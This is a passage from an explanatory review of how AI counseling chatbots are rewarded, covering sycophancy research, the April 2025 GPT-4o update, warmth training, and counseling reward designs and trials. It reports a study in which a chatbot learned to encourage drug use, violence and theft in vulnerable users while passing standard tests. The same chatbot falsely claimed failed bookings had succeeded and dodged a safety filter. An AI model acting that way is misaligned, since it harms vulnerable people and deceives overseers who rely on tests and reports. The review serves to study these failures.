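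The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Another AI model wrote thousands of user profiles, covering 12 problems such as drinking, gambling, overspending and violence. Each profile gave the person's age, job, history and character, much as a chatbot's memory might, and was followed by a message about the problem. One user was a 49-year-old IT manager with high blood pressure who wanted to stop smoking but feared that quitting would make him less effective at work. His profile described him as someone who tends to follow suggestions without questioning them.

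The chatbot wrote one reply to each user, and another language model, playing the user, rated it. The researchers trained the chatbot to write more replies like those in the best-rated conversations and fewer like those in the worst-rated. They then collected new conversations with the updated chatbot and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

At first, all the simulated users gave good ratings to a chatbot that supported their harmful wishes. Before training, the chatbot almost never supported such wishes in the therapy setting. It began to within a few rounds of training, and later it encouraged violence, theft and drug use and gave advice on how to carry them out. The researchers had not shown it any examples of such replies. Its own replies varied a little at random, and those that were more supportive of the user's wish got better ratings, so each round made the chatbot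 more supportive.

Few real clients would reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues next made most of the users independent people who preferred sound advice. Only a small group, whose profiles implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, still rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this group was just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them in harmful behavior while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one example, the same trained model responded in opposite ways to two profiles that differed only in character traits. The result also held when the researchers distinguished the two groups by something other than gullibility.

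The formula suggests why the other 98% of ratings did not outweigh the harmful ones. It applies to each conversation x separately and has no term for how common that kind of conversation is, so a model that can tell the groups apart earns the most reward by treating them differently. In practice, a model needs enough examples to learn the distinction, and 2% was evidently enough.

This made the problem hard to detect. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and offensive language on the trained models. Even when every user had rewarded harmful replies, the scores often barely changed. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before training. The tests contained few conversations like the ones in which the models had learned to misbehave.

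The researchers also tried two safeguards. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This reduced the harmful encouragement only slightly, but it improved scores on the standard tests, which could mislead a developer into thinking the problem was gone. Second, they had another AI model remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly, whatever the user's rating. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked reliably. In the therapy setting, the chatbot could learn harmful behavior from the borderline conversations the filter let through.

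In a separate setting, the chatbot tried to book travel and the booking system failed. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, but when trained with the filter, it learned instead to talk users out of the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch.

When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A developer therefore could not rely on the model's explanations to expose the problem. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, so it is weak evidence of any intention to manipulate.

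The experiment has major limitations. No real person took part, and the researchers scripted the preferences that the chatbot exploited. The results show what training on such ratings can do, but not how many people would give them. Each therapy conversation consisted of one message and one reply, so the user had no time to regret the advice. User ratings were also the main reward, whereas commercial developers combine them with other rewards. The researchers saw similar behavior in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are also small by current standards. They argue that a real-world version would be costly and possibly unethical, since it would mean deploying chatbots that might harm people.

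Later research supports one part of the result and qualifies another. To test whether models adapt their agreement to the user, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to invite undeserved agreement, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user. A profile that fitted the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. So personal details affect when commercial models agree, although this experiment did not look for harm aimed at vulnerable people.

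Training on approval seems to strengthen or weaken a tendency toward sycophancy that most models already have. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) examined 741 saved versions of 30 models from different stages of training. Each test presented a moral verdict as the model's own, then had a user disagree without giving a reason. Most models already tended to give way before developers fine-tuned them and trained them on preferences. That later stage raised or lowered the likelihood of giving way, typically by about 11 percentage points.

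Huang and Cai also found that the later stage largely determined which questions a model gave way on. Two models with the same origin and similar average scores could have quite different weak points. Williams and colleagues similarly found that their trained models did well on general tests but badly with particular users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months after the simulation appeared, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, a chatbot that millions of people used. The update reached users on April 24 and 25, 2025. It added a new reward signal to the model's training, based on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes such as fresher data and better use of memory.

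Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a challenging reply 0.10 higher than a validating one, and users' ratings score it 0.10 lower. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have 20%, the challenging reply leads by 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06. With a β of 0.05, an even split becomes 23% validating and 77% challenging. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the lead falls to 0.02 and 40% of replies are validating, even though neither signal has changed and the primary one still has more weight.

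Before release, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's usual automated tests. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch thought its behavior was slightly off. Others were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.

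OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test could not have settled whether to release it, because the test relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal. A model that has learned to win thumbs-ups by flattery will also do well in a test that counts thumbs-ups.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, to limit the damage, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

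OpenAI promised to treat problems of behavior and personality as reasons to stop a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle changes. One of its main lessons was that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a focus of its safety work. Later that year, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and for replies to users with mental health problems.

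This account comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment. The company did not publish a comparison of the same update with and without users' ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI also saw some cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Still, unlike the simulation, the incident involved real users. Their approval went into the training, flattery increased, and other users' approval then helped get the model released.

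### Training a model to be warm

A developer might try to avoid these problems by leaving ratings out and training the chatbot only to sound kind, as a counselor should. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested what else changes when a model becomes warmer.

They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, and asked the original and fine-tuned models the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

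The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task, so this rise is substantial. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), in an article with the same title, gives the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack as an example. Most models label it a hoax, but a warm one might describe coughing as an interesting response.

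The gap between the warm and original models was larger when the user seemed to need comfort or was mistaken:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11 points |
| The question, an emotion and a wrong belief | 12.1 points |

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. When they fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, the models did about as well as the originals or better. This suggests that warmth caused the errors, not fine-tuning itself. The warm models generally did as well as the originals on tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but this explained little of the difference in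 accuracy. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, also often lowered accuracy, but less consistently.

This is compatible with the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which a warm tone by itself did not make people less willing to apologize. A writer can be warm and still disagree. But in the human conversations that models learn from, warmth often comes with agreement, so training a model to do more of one may bring more of the other. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models that serve users' well-being, describes the same shift from emotional support to endorsement when ratings reward affirmation. It cites reports in which people told a chatbot they were frightened by what they were experiencing, and the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation when it could have offered a mundane explanation.

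The warmth study used questions with definite answers because researchers can score them. Few questions in counseling have definite answers, but Ibrahim and colleagues report early signs that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice. Their training method was also simpler than that of a large commercial chatbot, which may reward accuracy as well as warmth. A developer who trains for warmth alone should expect accuracy to fall, although the study does not prove that warmth necessarily reduces accuracy.

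### Sycophancy in current models

Developers can also train directly against sycophancy. For GPT-5, OpenAI had an automated grader score replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score on test conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early measurements on real conversations, sycophantic replies from the fast model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

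These large improvements show that training on feedback does not inevitably produce sycophancy. The results still warrant some caution because the company trained the model against a measure of sycophancy and also used such a measure to report its success. If the grader misses a subtle kind of flattery, training will not remove it and it will not show up in the score.

A developer can also overcorrect for sycophancy. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Either fault could hurt a distressed user, and wet blanket replies would look like progress on a test that measures only sycophancy.

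Companies define and measure sycophancy differently, so their figures cannot be ranked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, however, used one measure to compare 14 models from five companies. Without a user profile, the models agreed inappropriately in 0.18% to 47.88% of cases, with Claude models among those close to zero. A matching profile raised the rate by only 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus, but by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, an older and smaller model.

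The messages in that comparison were designed to provoke sycophancy, so these rates are much higher than they would be in everyday use, and the newest models are missing. But the differences between the models show how much depends on the developer's choices. The models also did worst with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, who may be the people who most need a second opinion. Averaged over the 14 models, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 34.2% with these users, compared with 14.0% with users who seemed open to disagreement.

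### When a counselor hears the same praise

Human counselors also get mostly positive feedback, but it does not seem to change their work much. The therapists Goldberg and colleagues followed got nearly the same results year after year.

Part of the reason is that one counselor has too few clients to discover what pleases them. Suppose that 80% of clients like a validating style and 70% like a challenging one, as in the party example. By the same kind of calculation as for outcomes, a counselor who wanted to detect the difference would need to try each style on

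n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1²

or about 290 clients, far more than most of those therapists had. A large chatbot service collects enough ratings to reveal much smaller differences, and training will act on them whether or not anyone has noticed them.

Counselors can also discount praise. One who has learned that anxious clients need to face what they fear may still suggest going to the party, even if the client leaves less pleased. In a chatbot, only the other reward signals and the penalty for drift limit the influence of users' approval, and the GPT-4o update shows that a developer can weaken those other signals unintentionally.

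A counselor who becomes too agreeable affects a few dozen people a year and doesn't change how other counselors work. OpenAI's update changed the replies of a whole service in two days. The company also reversed it in about one day by restoring a saved version of the model, whereas a counselor who has spent ten years learning to please clients has no earlier version to restore.

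## What AI counseling systems are rewarded for today

Researchers who build AI for counseling rarely train it on users' thumbs-up ratings. Most have few real users to ask, and counseling transcripts are too private to share widely. For some years, they mainly trained models to imitate existing conversations. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 146 technical studies of emotional-support programs from 2020 to May 2024. Developers trained one much-cited 2020 program on a collection of empathetic conversations and judged it partly by how closely its wording matched the original replies. A model can learn to sound like a counselor this way, but the training doesn't measure whether a reply helped anyone.

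Newer systems also score the model's own replies. The scores come from simulated clients, standards that clinicians helped write, or a model that rates the transcript.

### Rewards from simulated clients

With simulated clients, developers can run thousands of sessions without putting anyone at risk, and they can check each client's state after every reply.

Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clients Stop Following*, found that the clients in earlier simulators often gave up all resistance after a few turns, so a counseling model could score well just by sounding empathetic. They built a simulator called CARS whose clients have reasons to resist. Each client has a diagram, like those cognitive behavioral therapists draw, that links the person's history to beliefs and habitual thoughts. One client might believe that attempting anything difficult leads to failure. If the counselor assigns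 this client homework, the simulator checks whether the assignment touches on that belief and whether the counselor's approach confirms or contradicts it. It then updates the client's emotional state and writes a reply of one or two sentences.

The counseling system, STREAMS, has two parts. One model, the Thinker, picks a strategy from a list of 15, such as encouragement, clarification or pointing out a contradiction. A second model, the Presenter, puts the strategy into words. Both first learned by imitation from 2,000 conversations written by GPT-5.4, which had about 80 examples of resistance from a therapy manual to draw on. The Thinker then practiced on simulated clients, with these rewards:

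| What happens in the session | Reward |
|---|---|
| The client's emotional score rises | Up to +1, in proportion to the rise |
| The client's emotional score falls | Down to −1, in proportion to the fall |
| The session moves forward a stage | +0.5 |
| The session moves forward while the emotional score is above 70 | +2.5 |
| The counselor strays from the current stage | −0.1 for each step |

The stages follow a standard therapy session, from the greeting and agenda through work on the client's thoughts to homework and feedback. The emotional score runs from 0 to 100. The simulator's instructions define it as the client's interest in and enjoyment of the conversation, so it does not measure depression or anxiety. If the score falls very low, the client ends the session.

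This makes the reward partly a simulated version of user approval. Suppose a counselor takes a client through six stages while the score stays at 75. The stage rewards come to 6 × 2.5, or 15. If another counselor spends the same six stages on a painful belief and the score stays at 60, the stage rewards come to only 6 × 0.5, or 3. The client who dreaded riding the elevator with a counselor would have had the second kind of session. Each client also has a preferred style of counselor, and matching it raises the score.

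Qin and colleagues use a separate emotion classifier to check the simulator's reports, so that the Thinker is not rewarded for a rise in the score that the client's words don't support. This makes the score more reliable, but it still measures only enjoyment. The reward for stages limits the problem somewhat, because a counselor who only chats pleasantly will not advance, though it could also make the counselor rigid. Four licensed therapists gave the system's handling of resistance an average rating of 3.27 out of 5 before reinforcement learning and 4.23 afterwards. They rated the client's progress lower, at 3.51, and the researchers suspect that the trained system applied its strategies too rigidly.

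The study also compared STREAMS with general-purpose models. An AI judge scored GPT-5.4 at 9.33 for skill in cognitive therapy with resistant clients, compared with 7.87 for STREAMS. Qin and colleagues argue that the judge was wrong, because general-purpose models tended to avoid the resistance by explaining psychology or asking for more information. They may be right, but the therapists did not rate any of the general-purpose models working alone, so their ratings cannot show whether the judge was wrong.

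Other systems reward different signs of a good session. Zhang, An and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSAGE*, divide a first session of cognitive behavioral therapy into 11 stages. At each turn, a trained program chooses one of seven intentions, such as to support, clarify or identify feelings, and a language model writes the reply. With the researchers' settings, the reward is

R = 0.5 × relevance + 0.5 × self-disclosure − 0.001 × turns

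Relevance estimates how well the reply follows from what the client said and serves the stage's goal. Self-disclosure counts first-person pronouns and mentions of personal matters such as family and work. Turns measures time spent in the current stage and carries a tiny penalty. A reply with a relevance of 1.2 and a self-disclosure score of 0.6, five turns into a stage, would earn 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.005 = 0.895.

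Clients need to talk about themselves, but counting pronouns is a crude way to measure whether this helps them. "I know I always ruin things for myself" contains three pronouns, so a counselor who kept a depressed client repeating such thoughts could score well on this part of the reward.

DeepSAGE elicited more self-disclosure than the alternatives, as its developers had trained it to do. With anxious clients it scored 0.648, compared with 0.487 for a model given only instructions for each stage. But a version that picked its intentions at random scored 0.611, so about three-quarters of the advantage did not depend on what the program had learned from the reward. Training made a clearer difference to how fully clients met the goals of the stages (0.849 against 0.766).

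The researchers also measured relief from distress as the gap between the client's distress at the start of the session and its lowest point during the session. A client who cheered up briefly and then felt worse would still count as relieved. On this measure, an ordinary language model with a simple instruction to be supportive did better than DeepSAGE with depressed clients.

The most serious gap appeared in a safety test. When simulated clients mentioned suicide, abuse, psychosis or a medical emergency, the trained program consistently chose to identify unhelpful thoughts. Referring the client to emergency help was not among the seven intentions it could choose from, so training could not have taught it to do that. Zhang, An and colleagues say nobody should use the system with real people in its current form.

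A third system, from *PSY-STEP* (2026), combines a simulated client with an AI evaluator that scores possible replies from 1 to 5 for empathy and for how well they follow the treatment plan. The researchers turned these scores into 26,576 pairs of better and worse replies and 6,136 pairs of better and worse plans. A model trained on these pairs learns to be empathetic and to keep to its plan, but keeping to the plan is a mistake if it is wrong for the client.

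### How well simulated clients match real ones

A counselor who practices on unrealistic clients may learn the wrong habits. The novices in the study by Louie and colleagues became less empathetic when their simulated clients did not respond to empathy. Reinforcement learning can exploit such flaws in simulated clients much more thoroughly than a novice can in a 20-minute exercise.

*CounselTraj* (Qi and Inaba, 2026) compared four collections of synthetic counseling conversations with three collected from people. Average length ranged from 6 to 18 turns in the synthetic collections and from 36 to 38 in the human ones. Human clients usually began with short answers, opened up in the middle and said less again toward the end. Synthetic clients tended to explain their whole problem at once. They also gave fewer brief answers, expressed more positive emotion and asked for advice more often, which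 Qi and Inaba interpret as excessive cooperation.

Even the human conversations are an imperfect standard. In the largest collection, KokoroChat, trained counselors played both counselor and client. The second collection came from videos of counseling. In the third, a language model had probably rewritten the clients' words to protect their privacy, and those clients behaved much like the synthetic clients.

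To make synthetic sessions more realistic, Qi and Inaba trained a model to plan them. It learned the typical order of questions, reflections, short answers and disclosures from 1,006 KokoroChat sessions, then expanded short synthetic conversations into long ones. The researchers trained a counseling model on more than 10,000 of these expanded conversations. They had chosen the KokoroChat sessions partly because the person playing the client gave them at least 80 points in feedback, so approval still influenced the training data. AI judges preferred the longer conversations, but this does not show that their clients behave as real clients would.

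Researchers usually try to validate simulators by asking experts whether a conversation looks plausible. Four specialists in cognitive behavioral therapy reviewed 120 conversations with CARS. They gave the version that Qin and colleagues used in their main experiments an average of 3.87 out of 5 for whether the resistance was of the intended type and 3.96 for whether its timing and strength made sense. The simulator's changes in emotion matched the experts' judgment 81.3% of the time. For DeepSAGE, six experts reviewed 18 conversations. They agreed that about two-thirds resembled real counseling, but rated only half positively for recognizable counseling processes such as exploration and reflection.

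These are reasonable results for a training exercise. But if a simulator is used as a reward, its clients must both act like real clients and improve in response to the same things that help real people. Neither expert review tested the second requirement. A simulated client could resist convincingly for ten minutes and then recover after a remark that would make no difference to a real one. Qin and colleagues say that their results are not evidence that patients benefit.

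### Clinicians' standards

Clinicians can judge replies without waiting to see whether a client improves, and they are less likely than clients to reward flattery. But their time is expensive, and developers often need tens of thousands of judgments, so clinicians may write the standards while a language model applies them.

Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) built the dataset for *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* from 26,483 messages in which people described a problem, on subjects from depression to family conflict. For each message, four language models from a pool of 20 each wrote a reply. GPT-4o then scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven principles, which the researchers had developed with experts in social work and psychiatry. Four of the principles cover empathy, relevance, clarity and safety. The other three cover whether the reply encourages clients to explore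 their own thoughts, supports their independence, and suits their readiness to change.

The researchers kept pairs of replies whose average scores differed by at least one point. They trained a reward model on about 34,000 pairs and used it to train counseling models. The best of these beat GPT-4o in 87% of comparisons, and in 77% when the researchers asked it to write replies of similar length to GPT-4o's. GPT-4o judged both tests and had also supplied the original scores. The results therefore show that the model learned to write replies that GPT-4o rates highly according to these principles.

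Two professional therapists checked 200 of the pairs. They agreed with GPT-4o's choice in 92% and 85% of cases, and with each other in 87%. This suggests GPT-4o applied the principles about as consistently as a therapist would, at least when the replies differed clearly in quality. The researchers had removed the close calls, where therapists would probably disagree more. The reward models matched GPT-4o's choices about 98% of the time, more often than either therapist did, so any bias in GPT-4o's judgment would pass through them into the counseling model.

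The principles might also discourage some useful replies. One is that a reply should avoid any content that could distress the client, but treatment for anxiety often involves distress. Another is that the counselor should validate the client's feelings and experiences, and none specifically requires correcting a client's misunderstanding. A reply that suggested going to the party for half an hour could lose points for being upsetting, although it might gain some for building confidence. Either way, the judge scores a single reply to a single message, without any information about whether the person went.

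Clinical standards can also target sycophancy directly. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) covers conversations for autistic children based on applied behavior analysis, which uses instructions, help and praise to teach skills. If a child answers wrongly, the therapist should give neutral feedback and repeat or simplify the question. Language models often praise the child or go along with a change of subject. If the therapist asks which animal barks and the child says "cat", a sycophantic model might reply, "Yes, a cat! Which animal barks?" A better reply would be, "Let's try again. Which animal barks?"

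The two replies differ only at the beginning. Standard preference training would push down the probability of every word in the worse reply, including the perfectly good question at the end, and this can damage a model's language. Lai and colleagues therefore give the words different weights:

log π_w(y) = Σ w_t × log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y is the worse reply, y_t is its word (or part of a word) at position t, x is the conversation so far, and y_<t is everything earlier in the reply. The weight w_t is typically above 1 where the two replies differ and below 1 where they are the same, so training mostly discourages "Yes, a cat!" rather than the question.

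To get examples, the researchers took records of real therapy conversations, had a language model invent wrong or evasive answers from the child, and let a counseling model respond. GPT-4.1 then changed as few words as possible to produce a better or worse version of each response. An expert with four years' experience in autism treatment removed about 9% of the pairs for breaking the method's rules, which left 912 for training and 182 for testing. A human expert judged how often three trained models avoided sycophancy in the test:

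| Training | Replies without sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Original models | 30–35% |
| Imitation of therapy conversations | 57–65% |
| Standard preference training as well | 80–88% |
| Training weighted by word (TD-DPO) | 89–93% |

The large improvement shows that developers can reduce a specific fault if clinicians can define it precisely. Imitating therapists was not enough, because the model saw few examples of what to avoid. But the test questions came from the same procedure as the training examples. A model that never praised the child would also get a perfect score, even though praise for correct answers is part of the treatment. To guard against this, the researchers had experts rate whole conversations in which GPT-4o played the child. No children took part, so the study can't show whether any would learn more.

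### Estimates of the alliance

Another possible signal is how real clients rate their relationship with the counselor. *CARE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 793 text-based sessions between professional counselors and 82 clients on a Chinese counseling platform. After each session, the client answered 12 questions about the working alliance. The researchers trained a model to predict these answers from the transcript and explain them. They tested it only on clients whose sessions were not in the training data.

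The counselors had filled in a matching questionnaire, and their ratings correlated only weakly with their clients' (0.30 for agreement on goals, 0.30 for tasks and 0.22 for the bond). CARE's correlations were more than 70% higher (at least 0.51 for goals and tasks and 0.37 for the bond). The counselors' weak correlations agree with other evidence that counselors misjudge what clients think. However, the comparison favors CARE, because its developers had trained it to predict clients' ratings, while the counselors were reporting their own view of the relationship.

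The explanations are less certain than the scores. GPT-4o drafted them after seeing the client's rating, and an expert revised them. In one explanation, the client gave a low score because the counselor offered no practical suggestions. That may be right, or the client may have had a reason that never came up in the conversation.

CARE is an aid for human counselors, and its developers did not use it to train a chatbot. Its predictions may be only weakly related to recovery. If they correlate at 0.5 with clients' ratings, and those ratings correlate at 0.28 with outcomes, the predictions would correlate with outcomes at roughly 0.14 (0.5 × 0.28), assuming they contain no other information about recovery. Someone who used the predictions to guess which of two clients had the better outcome would be right about 54% of the time.

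A chatbot trained to raise the score could weaken even this link. It might learn phrases that usually occur in good sessions, such as a reminder of shared goals, without agreeing on any goals with the client. Still, CARE's is the only one of these signals that began with real clients' opinions of their own counseling.

### Adjustment between sessions

A system can also change its approach without retraining. *TheraMind* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot designed for a course of six sessions. During each session, the chatbot estimates the patient's emotion and whether the patient is cooperating, looks up relevant details from earlier sessions, and decides whether to be supportive or challenging. After the session, a language model uses the transcript to score how well the current type of therapy worked, and the system then keeps that therapy or picks another. For example,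 it may switch to a more open-ended approach if a patient shows little interest in the exercises of cognitive behavioral therapy.

This resembles a counselor using progress feedback, except that the patient never fills in a questionnaire. The system estimates its results from the conversation, which is how human counselors came to overestimate theirs. A patient who politely says the session was helpful might get the same treatment again while becoming more depressed.

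Hu and colleagues tested TheraMind on simulated patients based on 100 Chinese case reports, ten from each of ten problem categories. Trained raters gave it higher marks than other systems, especially for consistency and flexibility over several sessions. But the simulator had a guide, prepared in advance from the case report, with goals for each of the six sessions. The patient's progress may therefore have depended partly on the guide rather than on the chatbot's choice of therapy. TheraMind also adjusts to each patient separately, so what it learns from one anxious student does not help it treat the next.

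### Trials with real people

The best-known clinical trial of a generative AI counselor tested Therabot, a smartphone chatbot from Dartmouth College. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned them to use Therabot or join a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 106 people used the chatbot. On average, their depression symptoms fell by 51%, their anxiety symptoms by 31% and their concerns related to eating disorders by 19%.

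These percentages include ordinary recovery, so the comparison with the waiting list matters more. Dartmouth describes the improvements as significant, but people on a waiting list have no new program to use and no reason yet to expect to feel better. The trial is therefore good evidence that Therabot was better than waiting, but much weaker evidence that its counseling was better than another friendly chatbot's would have been.

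Pooled results are smaller. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) combined ten studies of depression with 1,301 participants and found a benefit of *d* = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62). In eight studies of anxiety, the benefit was close to zero (0.03). *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 18 studies with 3,477 people, which found benefits of 0.26 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety. The confidence intervals of the two anxiety results overlap slightly, so the results may not conflict. Most of the 18 studies lasted eight weeks or less, and many compared the chatbot with a waiting list, a book or no treatment. They date from 2016 to 2024, when many chatbots were far simpler than today's.

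A longer trial was less encouraging. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports on a randomized trial of a maternal health chatbot with 400 people. After 12 months, the two groups differed by only 0.23 points on the PHQ-9 and 0.10 points on a similar anxiety questionnaire. The chatbot also made no difference to emergency visits, postpartum checkups, use of effective contraception or hours of sleep. It was a general health assistant for new parents, not a counselor, so the result is weak evidence about Therabot, but benefits seen after a few weeks may not last a year.

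Comparing a counseling chatbot with another chatbot helps show what its special design adds. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot that randomly assigned 185 adults to a chatbot that practiced solution-focused therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to questionnaires alone. With about 62 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.5 or larger in *d*. The difference between two chatbots could easily be smaller than that and still matter to a service with millions of users.

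Like most trials of progress feedback, these trials can't show whether a chatbot learns from experience, because they don't compare later users with earlier ones. It is also unclear whether developers updated any of the models during a trial. A trial's results apply most directly to the version people used, and a later update could make the chatbot better or worse.

### What companies measure

Companies have more users than any of these trials had participants, but most of their published tests evaluate the model's replies. For example, OpenAI's tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance can catch flattering or harmful replies, but a model could pass every test without its users feeling any better a month later.

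Companies with mental health products have run trials, but these don't always measure symptoms. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* compared Woebot Health's generative AI chatbot with an older, rule-based version. The trial randomly assigned 160 people to the two versions for two weeks, with no follow-up. This isolates the effect of generative AI well, but two weeks is too short to learn much about recovery. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included researchers from the company Limbic, reports a randomized trial of whether AI could get people more involved in therapy. More involvement may help clients who would otherwise give up, but it is not itself an improvement in their condition.

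The measurements closest to those of a good counseling clinic come from Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who studied a large model designed for mental health. In the study, 305 adults used the model and answered questionnaires about their symptoms, social connections and personal goals every two weeks for six weeks, and again at ten weeks. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the chatbot's effect from ordinary recovery.

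### How many learn from outcomes

None of the eight research systems learns from real clients' later outcomes. STREAMS, DeepSAGE and the model in *PSY-STEP* learn from simulated clients, and Qi and Inaba's model imitates synthetic sessions. Zhang, Eack and Chen's model learns from GPT-4o's scores, and the autism model learns from edited replies. TheraMind scores its own transcripts. CARE learns from real clients' ratings of the alliance, not from changes in their symptoms.

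Companies may train on outcomes without publishing that they do. Hull and colleagues collected the kind of data this would require, repeated symptom scores from the same users over ten weeks, and used it to evaluate their chatbot.

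## How an AI counselor could learn from clients' outcomes

A service that collects users' symptom scores over several weeks has data it can use to learn from outcomes. It still has to work out which of the chatbot's behaviors helped, change the others, and check that the changes do more good than harm. Most of these steps have a precedent in ordinary counseling, but none of the systems discussed so far combines them all.

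### From one user's score to a new version

Suppose Ben, whose OQ-45 score rose from 75 to 90 with a human counselor, had gone to a chatbot instead. He agrees to let the service follow his progress and fills in the questionnaire before his first conversation, which gives a baseline of 75. The service compares him with past users who had similar scores and problems, and predicts a score of about 68 after four weeks.

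At four weeks, Ben scores 88, well outside the usual range, so the software raises an alert. The chatbot then asks him about the same things as Lambert's second questionnaire: whether he feels understood, how much he wants to change, who supports him and what else has happened lately. If he says the conversations go in circles, the chatbot can stop exploring his feelings and help him plan one small step. If he has become much worse or mentions suicide, the service refers him to a human clinician.

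So far, the service has helped only Ben. To improve the chatbot for other people, clinicians read the conversations of users who got worse, alongside those of similar users who got better. They need both, because a habit that turns up in most failures may be just as common in successes. Suppose they notice that in the conversations of users who got worse, the chatbot often wrote excuses for getting out of social plans. The excuses may not be why those users got worse, so the developer trains a new version to test, which asks about the user's fear before it writes an excuse. The developer randomly assigns new users to the old or new version and compares their scores four weeks and three months later.

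The last step is a release test, with conditions the developer sets before seeing any results. The new version must not increase deterioration by more than a small margin, overall or in any group named in advance, and good approval ratings cannot make up for a failure. OpenAI promised a similar rule after the GPT-4o episode, but that rule doesn't require the company to find out how users are doing weeks later.

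A strict margin requires many users. Suppose that 5% of users deteriorate with the old version, and the developer wants to rule out a rise to 5.5%. With a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of passing a version that is no worse, the number of users with follow-up scores for each version is

n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.005²

or about 23,500. A large chatbot company could manage this, but a small one would have to accept a wider margin. A margin of two percentage points needs only about 1,500 users per version, but it could let through a version that harms one more user in every hundred.

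| Step | In human counseling | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, expected course and alert | Clinics with progress feedback already do this | The same, with more past users to compare |
| Change of approach or referral | The counselor decides | Software can respond at once, and clinicians take over serious cases |
| Review of failed cases | A supervisor or coach reviews one counselor's sessions | Clinicians review a sample from the whole service |
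| Randomized comparison of versions | Nobody can run the same counselor in two versions | The developer can assign thousands of users to each version |
| Release test | A counselor's new habit reaches clients immediately | The developer can hold a new version back |

### Steps that researchers have tried

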